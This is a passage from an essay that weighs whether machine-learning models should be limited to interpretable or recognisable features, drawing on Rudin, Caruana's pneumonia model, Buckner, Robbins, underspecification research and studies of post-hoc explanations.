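For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives. CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

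$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the second adds $\lambda$ for every rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

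COMPAS is a weak point of comparison, though. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model had no advantage over a public one, but not whether features that people cannot recognise would have predicted better than age and past offences.

Rudin's more general reason to expect accurate, interpretable models is that many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well. The Rashomon set, as she calls it, contains all models whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. She offers this as a reason to look for simple models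 and does not claim to prove that they exist.

Images are harder because a short list of pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin describes a network that learns prototypes, which are patches of training images such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new bird by adding up how closely parts of the picture resemble these patches, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But the network also learns how to judge resemblance, so two throats might match because of a pixel pattern that nobody can see. A reader can check that the network compared throats but not which features of the throats it used, so this limits features much less strictly than three rules about age and offences do.

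Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but think that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that people should acknowledge this openly. Rudin's policy proposals would not settle those cases. She suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. London could accept both. He and Rudin disagree in practice only where the opaque model is clearly better, and she wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

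### If the opaque model really is more accurate

London wrote that, without evidence of offsetting benefits, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend the preference even where it means using a somewhat less accurate model. Like Buijsman, they argue that accuracy is wasted if clinicians ignore the output. They cite algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

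An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose doctors working alone are right 70% of the time, an opaque model 90% and a readable one 85%. If doctors adopt the opaque model's answer in 40% of cases and the readable model's in 80%, and whether they adopt it does not depend on who is right, they will be right 78% of the time with the opaque model and 82% with the readable one.

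Hatherley and his co-authors add that clinicians do not always put accuracy first. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. Even if the preference for readable systems is a prejudice, designers have a reason to satisfy it, because a system can't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it.

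This last argument, from aversion, is weaker than it seems because it supports any system doctors will accept, including one that only appears easy to understand. It also has to be weighed against the danger of overreliance, which Dell'Acqua observed in recruiters using an accurate system. Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that accurate systems had benefited patients, but the Swedish MASAI trial has since found more cancers with an opaque network. They also cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. They would allow opaque systems in medicine but object to automatically putting accuracy first.

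### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that London defends is also a favourite example among supporters of the second view. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. Another method learned readable rules, and one of these showed the asthma pattern that intensive care had produced.

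Nobody saw this pattern in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network had probably learned it too, since the rules contained it. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant patients had also received unusually intensive care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression, where they could easily correct the weight on asthma.

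Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model. It calculates the probability of death $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve, learned from the data, that gives a patient's points for one input variable. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of variables, and the constant $\beta_0$ sets the starting risk. A doctor can look at every curve as a graph and every pair as a heat map. A patient might start at the average risk of roughly 10%, or −2.2 on the formula's scale. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one more point, which raises it to about 30%.

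The team trained the model on records of 14,199 patients, each described by 46 variables. It had 56 terms, and the one for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training data, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Editing the finished model is also safer than deleting the asthma variable and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining terms change when a correlated variable is removed, so part of the asthma pattern might move to a term such as wheezing.

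The readable model did not score poorly. The table gives the AUC of each method on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Readable model, single variables | 0.854 | 0.780 |
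| Readable model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison leaves out the neural network. According to the same paper, the 1990s network beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, while the readable model beat it by 0.014, so the network may perform slightly better. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, says the new models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

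Caruana's team reports no score for the edited model, and an ordinary test could not show whether the edit improved it. The test patients came from the same records, so correcting the term would probably lower the score. London's rule that a model should do only the task it was tested on would have prevented the error without anyone reading the model, but it would also have ruled out using the model to decide whom to admit, which is what the hospitals wanted it for. Doctors can try to adapt a readable model to that use if they know enough medicine to correct the right terms.

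People also have to find the dangerous terms. In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps again because such patients receive earlier or more intensive care. The abstract reports that the old rule-based system had missed the problems with chest pain and heart disease, so being able to read that system hadn't revealed every problem in the data. The model for hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms. The team sorts them by how much they affect each patient's prediction, which is practical, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

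### Two different complaints

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. One is that a model is inscrutable, meaning its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person could work out in their head how the model turns inputs into outputs. This is easier if there are few variables and the output changes steadily, always in the same direction and without sudden jumps.

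A model is nonintuitive if people can see which relationship it uses but cannot explain why that relationship should hold. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. The rule would be simple to state, but the fruit would make no sense as a reason for advertising a particular shoe.

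Developers can answer the complaint about inscrutability with a simpler model or a faithful description. One way to answer the complaint about nonintuitive rules, Selbst and Barocas write, is to limit a model to features with a "manifest relationship" to the outcome. The two complaints are harder to separate with images because, if Ilyas and colleagues are right, even a faithful description of unrecognisable features would mean nothing to a reader.

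Much of Rudin's case concerns inscrutability. Anyone can follow the three rules that match COMPAS, but that doesn't settle whether a court should count being 19 against a man. The asthma term was also easy to read. It alarmed the doctors because it contradicted what they knew, so Selbst and Barocas would call it counterintuitive, not nonintuitive. The difference matters when reviewing a model, because a doctor who expects asthma to be dangerous will notice a term that treats it as protective, but one who has no expectation about a variable has nothing to compare its term with.

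Selbst and Barocas do not think intuition should be the final test of the relationships a model uses. People can use intuition to recognize relationships that are obviously good or bad, but not to judge true patterns that nobody would have imagined, which are where machine learning is most valuable. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. Selbst and Barocas would ask developers to document how they built a model and why, so that others can judge whether they took care.

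### What institutions owe the people they decide about

Several philosophers defend explanation for reasons that would hold even if opaque models always gave better results. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* appeals to informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent their own interests to an institution that has power over them. Someone applying for a benefit needs to know the rules in order to plan around them, and how officials applied them in order to contest a refusal. Bram Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that people cannot shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't know what drives life-changing decisions about them. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that power is legitimate only if competent members of the wider community can establish that those who hold it are using it properly,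 so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them.

All three arguments count against features that nobody can name. If an office refuses a claim because of a weighted sum that has no meaning to anyone, the claimant cannot correct a mistake in it or act differently next time, and the public cannot judge whether the sum was a proper reason to refuse. The arguments do not rule out features that people cannot change, such as age, because a claimant can still point out that the office recorded their age wrongly.

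These arguments apply better to courts, lenders and welfare offices than to reading a scan. A patient with a suspected tumour usually has no dispute with the radiologist and mostly wants the right answer. The arguments are stronger in medicine when a model is used to allocate scarce beds or places in intensive care, because giving a place to one patient means denying it to another. Selbst and Barocas also discuss autonomy and dignity as reasons for explanation, and conclude that these reasons don't fully address what worries people about automated decisions. A person may, for example, get a clear explanation of a rule that should never have been adopted.

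### Recognisable features that are bad reasons

An obvious objection to the second view is that a feature can be easy to recognise and still be a bad basis for a decision. Asthma was a recorded variable with a familiar name, and it made every readable model in the pneumonia study misleading. Rudin mentions a 1928 scoring system for parole that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A rule that permits only recognisable features would have allowed all three.

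Defenders can reply that people can condemn the parole score today because they can read it. Rudin contrasts such cases with the California wildfires of 2018, when Google showed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other measurements showed that it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could see that the ratings were wrong, but she expects they will never find out why.

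The reply is sound, but it depends on someone knowledgeable inspecting the model. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about age 86, and Caruana's team could not say whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump is an accident of the data. Reviewers can also approve a term because they can think of a plausible explanation for it, as surgeons once did with radical mastectomy. Researchers sometimes catch a bad feature in an opaque model, too. Rudin cites a team who noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable", printed on some X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. She believes an interpretable model would have made this impossible to miss. Even when people can recognise a feature, they still have to decide whether it is an acceptable reason.

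### Unfamiliar features that may be real

The opposite objection is that a limit would exclude true signs that people have not learned to see. Researchers at Google trained neural networks to tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina with high accuracy, although eye specialists knew of no visible sign of it. The retina may also contain unnoticed signs of disease, which a model restricted to recognisable features could not use.

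Rudin answers that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too, provided the model is flexible enough to express it. This is plausible for tables of named variables, but for retinal images somebody would first have to work out what to measure. She also accepts the use of opaque models while researchers are still exploring a problem, so they could use the network to learn that there is something to look for before anyone relies on it for a diagnosis.

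However, a predictive feature might be an artefact of the network rather than a property of the world. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) raises this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, which discusses predictive features that networks use but people do not perceive. He thinks the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which can be useful for prediction but arise from the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is coming from, but there is no flare in the scene.

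His closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves only squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there, so whether it helps or misleads depends on what the engineer wants to know.

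Buckner does not conclude that unfamiliar features are artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that look uniformly dark to most people, and those contrasts are real. He also discusses AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and that beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. He speculates that it may have relied on patterns spread along the whole molecule, too complex for a person to grasp. (He uses "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, but his question applies to any unrecognisable feature.)

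He proposes three ways to tell the difference.

1. *Origin.* Researchers can find out which design choices produce a feature. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Engineers traced these to the step size in one operation, and a different method reduced them.
2. *Triangulation.* Researchers can analyse the same data with many different methods. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be a product of any one of them.
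3. *Intervention.* Researchers can change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Buckner once had migraine auras only when he cycled through a particular forest in sunlight, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly. Taking medicine for the migraine would have done nothing to the trees.

To triangulate a feature in retinal images, researchers would need to vary the camera and the clinic as well as the network, because a second network could be responding to the same quirk of either. Intervention is a demanding test for diagnosis, since a rash is a real sign of measles even though covering it up does not cure the disease. Buckner accepts that causal control may be too much to ask in some sciences, and that showing a pattern holds across many situations might be enough.

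The asthma pattern would do well on these tests. Rules, logistic regression and the later readable model all found it, and it came from how hospitals treated their patients, not from a quirk of the algorithms. It was still a dangerous reason to send someone home. A retinal feature, by contrast, might have a sound link to a disease but no name. Someone who holds the second view can keep excluding such a feature and accept that some patients will be diagnosed later. Or they can count it as checkable because experts have established where it comes from and when it fails, even though no one can see it in the photograph. That would bring them close to Durán's version of the first view.

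## Third view: the limit should depend on the setting, and low-stakes uses need little

People who hold the third view would not judge an unnamed retinal feature until they knew what it was for. A feature that nobody can name may work well for sorting an archive of old eye photographs, but it needs much closer scrutiny if a clinic uses it to decide who gets treatment. On this view, fragile features, shortcuts and unrecognisable features do harm only under certain conditions, so anyone who proposes a limit should first find out whether those conditions hold.

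### Five questions about the setting

A rough calculation helps to identify the conditions. Suppose a feature misleads the model in a share $q$ of cases, where it adds $h$ errors per case, and helps in all the others, where it prevents $g$ errors per case. Excluding the feature then prevents $qh - (1-q)g$ errors per case on average. If an error costs $c$, and the extra training and review cost $k$ per case, a limit is worth having when

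$$c\,\big[\,qh - (1-q)g\,\big] > k$$

Suppose the feature prevents 2 errors in every 100 cases where it helps and adds 30 in every 100 where it misleads. Excluding it then reduces total errors only if it misleads in more than about 6% of cases. At 10%, excluding it prevents 12 errors per 1,000 cases, while at 5% excluding it adds 4.

The harm from an error multiplies both terms in the bracket, so high stakes alone do not justify a limit. A feature that prevents more errors than it causes becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, which is London's point about missed cancers. Low stakes count against a limit, because the errors it prevents may not matter enough to justify the work of imposing it.

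- Will conditions change after training? Shortcuts fail when they do, which raises $q$.
- Does anyone gain by misleading the model? An attacker looks for the cases where a feature fails, so past data no longer show how often it will.
- How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it? This sets $c$.
- Would anyone notice? If not, the failure continues and nobody learns what $q$ is.
- Can the person affected contest the result? A successful challenge reverses an error and so lowers its cost. People may also be owed a chance to object for reasons that no count of errors includes, as Vredenburgh argues.

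The table applies these questions to three systems: a model that diagnoses disease from scans, a detector for harmful software (malware), and a program that sorts someone's own photographs.

| Question | Diagnostic model | Malware detector | Photo sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will conditions change? | Yes, between hospitals and scanners | Yes, constantly | Slowly |
| Does anyone gain by misleading it? | Seldom | Yes, the authors of malware | Hardly ever |
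| How bad is an error? | Possibly fatal | Costly and sometimes permanent | Trivial and easy to undo |
| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps not for years | Often only after the damage | Usually at once |
| Can the person affected contest it? | Yes, if they suspect an error | Rarely in time | Yes, by moving the picture |

The diagnostic model and the malware detector need different limits, and the photo sorter needs neither. A hospital should worry most about shortcuts such as the ruler beside the tumour. A security company should worry about features that an attacker can easily change, including ones that every analyst can name.

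### How much the setting can decide

Many philosophers of science think that facts about a setting can never settle such a choice. They argue from inductive risk: evidence is never conclusive, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong, which is partly a moral judgement. Justin Biddle has applied the argument to models that predict reoffending, whose developers must make choices such as whether to favour accuracy or interpretability.

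Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, answer that some of these choices need no moral judgement. They define a trade-off as a case where it is impossible to have both things fully and the choice between them is hard, with each option better in some respect and neither better overall. They claim that if people specify a model's domain and purpose well enough, one of these conditions fails, because either some model is both accurate and interpretable or one of the two qualities clearly matters more. They add that nobody seems to have proved that accuracy and interpretability conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness do.

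Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests are their example of having both qualities. Their example of a case where one clearly matters more is the protein network AlphaFold. Researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, and science is not close to understanding how proteins fold, so for now they should choose whichever model predicts best. Researchers are also likely to notice AlphaFold's errors, at least when they run the experiment.

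Scans are harder, because doctors want accuracy and also need to know when to distrust the model. Grote and Buchholz suggest a prototype network for mammograms, much like Rudin's for birds. They report that its accuracy comes close to the best available, but concede that calling such a network interpretable changes what the word means. They also suggest that researchers could start with an opaque model, learn which parts of it matter, and then train a simpler model to imitate it. In principle this could work for AlphaFold too, though they say nobody has tried it.

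When a model is only "close to the best", somebody has to decide whether a few more missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for reasoning that doctors can follow. That is a moral decision, and specifying the model's purpose often is too. In the pneumonia case, the hospitals could not work out from facts about prediction whether they ought to want a forecast of deaths under existing care or a guide to admissions. Grote and Buchholz claim only that epistemic reasons suffice in certain settings. They consider only models trained on labelled examples, not the large models trained on much of the internet, for which it is unclear even how to measure accuracy.

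### Robbins on which decisions need explaining

Microsoft, Google and several campaign groups have published principles that call for AI systems to be explainable or transparent. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that such principles are misdirected because the need for an explanation comes from what a decision can do to people, regardless of who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, for example, but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be unreasonable to insist that she be able to justify everything she does.

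Robbins concludes that nobody should leave decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, to machine learning. He argues that an explanation of a refusal helps only a reader who already knows which reasons are acceptable, for example that an applicant can be refused for heavy debt but not for height. Someone who knows this, he says, can write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program and doesn't need a model that learns.

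This catch is weaker than Robbins thinks. A bank may know that debt, savings and rent are proper reasons without knowing how much weight each deserves or how they combine. Caruana's readable model learned such weights and combinations from patient records, so a model limited to acceptable features still has plenty to learn. Robbins does allow for features that nobody has thought of. If a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether the link was real and, if so, add it to the rules.

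Robbins also argues that the explanation should go to the person using the model, who has to accept or overrule its answer and may be the only one able to judge the reasons. A loan applicant, for example, may not know whether a debt ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins accepts that applicants sometimes deserve an explanation too, so that they can contest a mistake or change their circumstances, but he treats this as a separate goal. The distinction matters for a limit on features because a feature that a loan officer can check may still mean nothing to the applicant.

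For decisions that need no explanation, Robbins would judge a model by its results alone. His examples are less harmless than he suggests.

One example is credit card fraud detection. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so a false alarm is merely annoying. But the customer gets no chance to correct the model when it misses a fraud, and fraudsters gain by finding out what it misses. Another example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He says it cannot cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he mentions a colleague's worry that operators may stop listening for the signs themselves. That worry seems realistic, because the recruiters who had an accurate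 system became less careful.

He also includes a network that classifies moles as malignant or harmless. Dermatologists find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to, so Robbins would not require an explanation from a network that outperforms them. He writes that the only consequence is a biopsy if the network labels a mole malignant, but he leaves out the patient whose melanoma it labels harmless. He does mention that the network performs poorly on dark skin, which he treats as a fault in performance and not in explanation. That is fair, since comparing error rates by skin colour would reveal it. But a shortcut such as the ruler might go undetected if the test photographs came from the same clinics as the training photographs. Robbins's principle is sound, but applying it requires more attention to the consequences of a negative result.

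### Sorting photographs and recommending films

Sorting holiday pictures is much closer to the harmless case. A non-robust feature does most damage when somebody deliberately alters the input, and nobody gains by making a stranger's phone label a dog as a cat. If such features also cause a few errors on unaltered pictures, the owner can see and correct them. Shortcuts also do little harm here. A sorter that recognises ships by the water around them will misfile a ship in dry dock, but the owner can move the picture.

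A limit could make the sorter worse. If the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 carried over to a collection of 10,000 photographs, the ordinary model would misfile about 475 of them and the adversarially trained one about 917. The owner would get nearly twice as many mistakes in return for protection against an attack that is unlikely to happen.

It is not clear that people want the most accurate recommender. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a simulation in which a less accurate recommender left simulated users more satisfied in the long run. Its mistakes occasionally showed them something unfamiliar, while a more accurate system kept repeating a favourite until they tired of it. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the result makes sense, and it is hard to imagine a similar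 finding about cancer screening. People do try to game recommenders. Some sellers buy fake reviews, for example, but a defence against tiny changes to pixels would not stop them because they tamper with ratings.

### Limits that protect privacy and choice

The law does restrict recommendation and advertising systems, but for other reasons. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) forbids online platforms from showing advertising that profiles people by sensitive data, such as their health or religion (Article 26), or any advertising based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor (Article 28). Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of the recommender that does not use profiling (Verfassungsblog,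 2023). According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules on recommenders are meant to improve users' information and choices.

None of these articles depends on whether a feature is robust or whether a person can name it. Religion is easy to recognise and may predict very well which advertisements someone will click on, but the law excludes it because people have an interest in keeping advertisers from using it. The version without profiling goes further and lets a user switch off a whole family of features, including good predictors, without giving a reason.

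Unrecognisable features still make such rules harder to enforce. A model might learn a combination of purchases and viewing times that closely tracks religion, even though the company never recorded anyone's faith. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the feature with data on people's religion, which the company is not supposed to use. A privacy limit on what a company records is therefore much easier to check than one on what its model infers.

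### Jokes and the wish to understand

Some people want to understand even a system that cannot hurt them. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. According to *It's No Joke*, a blog post quoting a Forbes article about the research, the team recruited 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes. Of the participants, 71% had known each other for more than five years. The algorithms picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, while the humans did so 57% of the time.

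Participants were still reluctant to rely on the recommender, partly because they thought a person's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand. Yeomans and colleagues conclude that a recommender has to be understood as well as accurate.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) explain in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that the recommender matches a person with others who have a similar sense of humour. People became more willing to use it once they had a better idea of why this general method works. The features stayed the same, so this remedy was much milder than requiring recognisable ones.

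People's trust in a system can change even when its output does not. Penn State describes an experiment in which some participants believed that a system recommended films based on the films' content, and others believed that it used demographic data. Participants trusted the system more when they believed it used content, although the researchers had made sure that the recommendations did not differ. A company could exploit this by giving a pleasant account of the features its system uses, so people's trust is poor evidence that the features are good.

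MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* cites an experiment at the fashion group Tapestry, from which Kate Kellogg concluded that people do not always trust interpretable models more. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that someone who thinks they understand a system may also feel entitled to overrule it, and may do so in the wrong cases. For example, given the accuracies from the joke experiment, people who used an opaque recommender half the time would choose correctly 59% of the time overall. If they used a clearer one 80% of the time but overruled it so often that their accuracy with it fell to 58%, the overall figure would drop to 57.8%. Sunstein and Gaffe regard the net effect of interpretability on accuracy as an open question.

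In a 2019 study, people distrusted algorithms most for tasks that seemed subjective, such as composing songs or suggesting romantic partners, and preferred them to human advisers for driving directions and weather forecasts. Yet a wrong forecast can do more harm than a bad song, for example by putting a sailor in danger. People's unease about algorithms seems to depend on how personal a task feels, so it is an unreliable guide to where limits are needed.

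### When people misjudge the stakes

The main objection to the third view is that people will call a use harmless when it isn't. Robbins concedes that it would be extremely difficult to establish that a system carries no risk of harm. In 2015, for example, Google's photo-sorting software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. The error was easy to see and reverse, so the system would have passed most of the five questions, but removing the label did not undo the insult. A developer who expected nothing worse than misfiled pet photos would have badly underestimated the harm an error could do.

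Small errors can also accumulate. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies how inequality and market concentration change when a recommender has only noisy evidence of whether someone shares the majority's taste. Such noise can hurt a minority. In an invented example, 80% of listeners prefer pop, 20% prefer jazz, and the system's evidence about each listener is right 70% of the time. Among 100 listeners, the evidence will point to jazz for 14 jazz lovers and 24 pop lovers. Pop is therefore the better guess even for listeners whose evidence points to jazz, so a system that maximizes accuracy will recommend pop to everyone. It will be right for 80% of listeners and wrong for every jazz lover, and jazz musicians will lose their audience.

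No single recommendation does much damage, but the same people receive all the bad ones. A limit on features would not help them, because it would probably make the evidence noisier, and the system in this example will not recommend any jazz until its evidence is right more than 80% of the time. The jazz lovers need better measurement, or a rule that the system must sometimes recommend for minority tastes.

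The target can be wrong as well. Kleinberg et al. (2024) discuss problems in which the real goal depends on a mental state that behaviour does not directly reveal. One of their examples is a smart pantry whose maker wants customers to enjoy it in the long term. If the pantry learned only from what its owner ate, it might fill up with crisps. The fault would lie in the target, even if the features behind that choice were robust, easy to name and very good at predicting what the owner would eat.

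Scale does change the case for a limit in one respect. Much of the cost of imposing a limit is fixed, so a company with a hundred million users pays very little per case, and a small harm to each user may be enough to justify the limit. The Digital Services Act also takes size into account. According to Verfassungsblog, it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to consider the design of their recommender systems when they do.

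Reuse is the harder problem. Training an image model from scratch takes many labelled pictures, so developers often start with a network trained on everyday photographs and train it further on a smaller medical collection. Esteva and colleagues did this for the 2017 skin cancer network that Robbins cites, starting from a network that had learned to sort ordinary pictures into 1,000 categories of object. Whoever trained that first network had no reason to exclude features that would be dangerous in a clinic. Further training changes the old features where that reduces errors on the medical images, but nothing in the procedure removes a fragile feature that still helps.

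That is how a feature could pass from a harmless use into a serious one. Finding out how often this happens, and how much harm it does, requires measurements on the medical models. Banning reuse would not remove the risk, because a network trained only on medical images can also learn non-robust features.

Defenders of the third view reply that each limit applies to a particular use of a model, so anyone who uses a model for something new has to ask the five questions again. Robbins's argument leads to the same rule, because if the need for an explanation comes from the decision, it can arise as soon as the model contributes to a different decision, even if its weights haven't changed.

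The reply works only if somebody notices that the use has changed. This is easy when a hospital buys a network and trains it on scans, but harder when the change is gradual, as when emergency operators come to depend on an alert that was supposed to be an extra. The new user also needs to know what the model was trained on and what its makers chose to ignore, and a developer who downloads a free network may know neither. Even a prompt, well-informed review comes after the model has learned its features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that a limit has to be imposed during training, a reviewer who finds an unacceptable feature cannot simply forbid it, and someone will have to retrain the model or find a way to repair it.

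## What happens when nobody decides before training, and how far it can be repaired

A developer with no rule about features can train a model first and check afterwards which features it uses. If people can reliably find and remove a bad feature at that stage, they can put off choosing between the three views until a model exists and its use is clear. If they can't, putting off the choice leaves the training procedure to determine which features the model uses.

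### Equal scores, different features

Ordinary training doesn't take into account whether a doctor or a judge would accept a feature. Suppose every malignant tumour in the training photographs from some clinics has an irregular border and a ruler beside it, and no harmless mole has either. A model that relies on the border and one that relies on the ruler will both score perfectly on test photographs from the same clinics. If another clinic puts a ruler beside every mole, the model that relies on rulers will classify all of them as malignant.

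D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. Much the same abundance of models gave Rudin hope of finding a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a procedure that compares models only by test score will return an arbitrary one, even if a better-founded model is available.

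They tested this by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a procedure's random choices. Fifty copies of a standard network, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Larger networks first trained on a much bigger collection reached 86.2% on ordinary images, but their scores on one kind of corrupted image still varied by 1.9 points. Language models that differed only in their seeds also varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

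The medical evidence is less dramatic. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For ten copies of a skin model, the variation exceeded ordinary sampling noise on only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the team calls this finding exploratory.

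When several models tie on test accuracy, choosing one with acceptable features need not lower that accuracy, which weakens London's assumption that a limit makes models less accurate. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves the score. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious mole, and the ink may reflect information that is not in the photograph. The best-scoring model then has to use the ink, and a limit that rules it out will lower the score. In either case, someone has to know what to test. A hospital can train ten copies of a model and keep the one that works best on images from a new camera, but only if someone thinks to test them on such images.

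### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Developers could instead inspect the finished model with post-hoc explanations. Researchers once used heat maps to discover that a model was recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for.

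They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always went with one class, $j$. To confirm that a model relied on it, they took inputs that the model had not put in class $j$, added the shortcut, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the shortcut} \mid \text{answer was not } j \text{ without it})$$

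They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every planted shortcut.

The experimenters then tried heat maps, lists of the training images that most influenced an answer, and concept tests, which measure how strongly a model responds to something the user has defined with examples. Heat maps and concept tests could pick out the tag or the stripes when the experimenters knew about them and looked at images that contained them. Both methods worked poorly for the blur. Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't use it.

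A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. The team compared heat maps from the shortcut model and a normal model on hand images without the tag. Three of the four heat-map methods gave a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, and the fourth gave 0.75. The team concludes that the maps would not alert a user. These numbers alone don't prove that, because the team counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did look different. But a user usually has no normal model to compare with.

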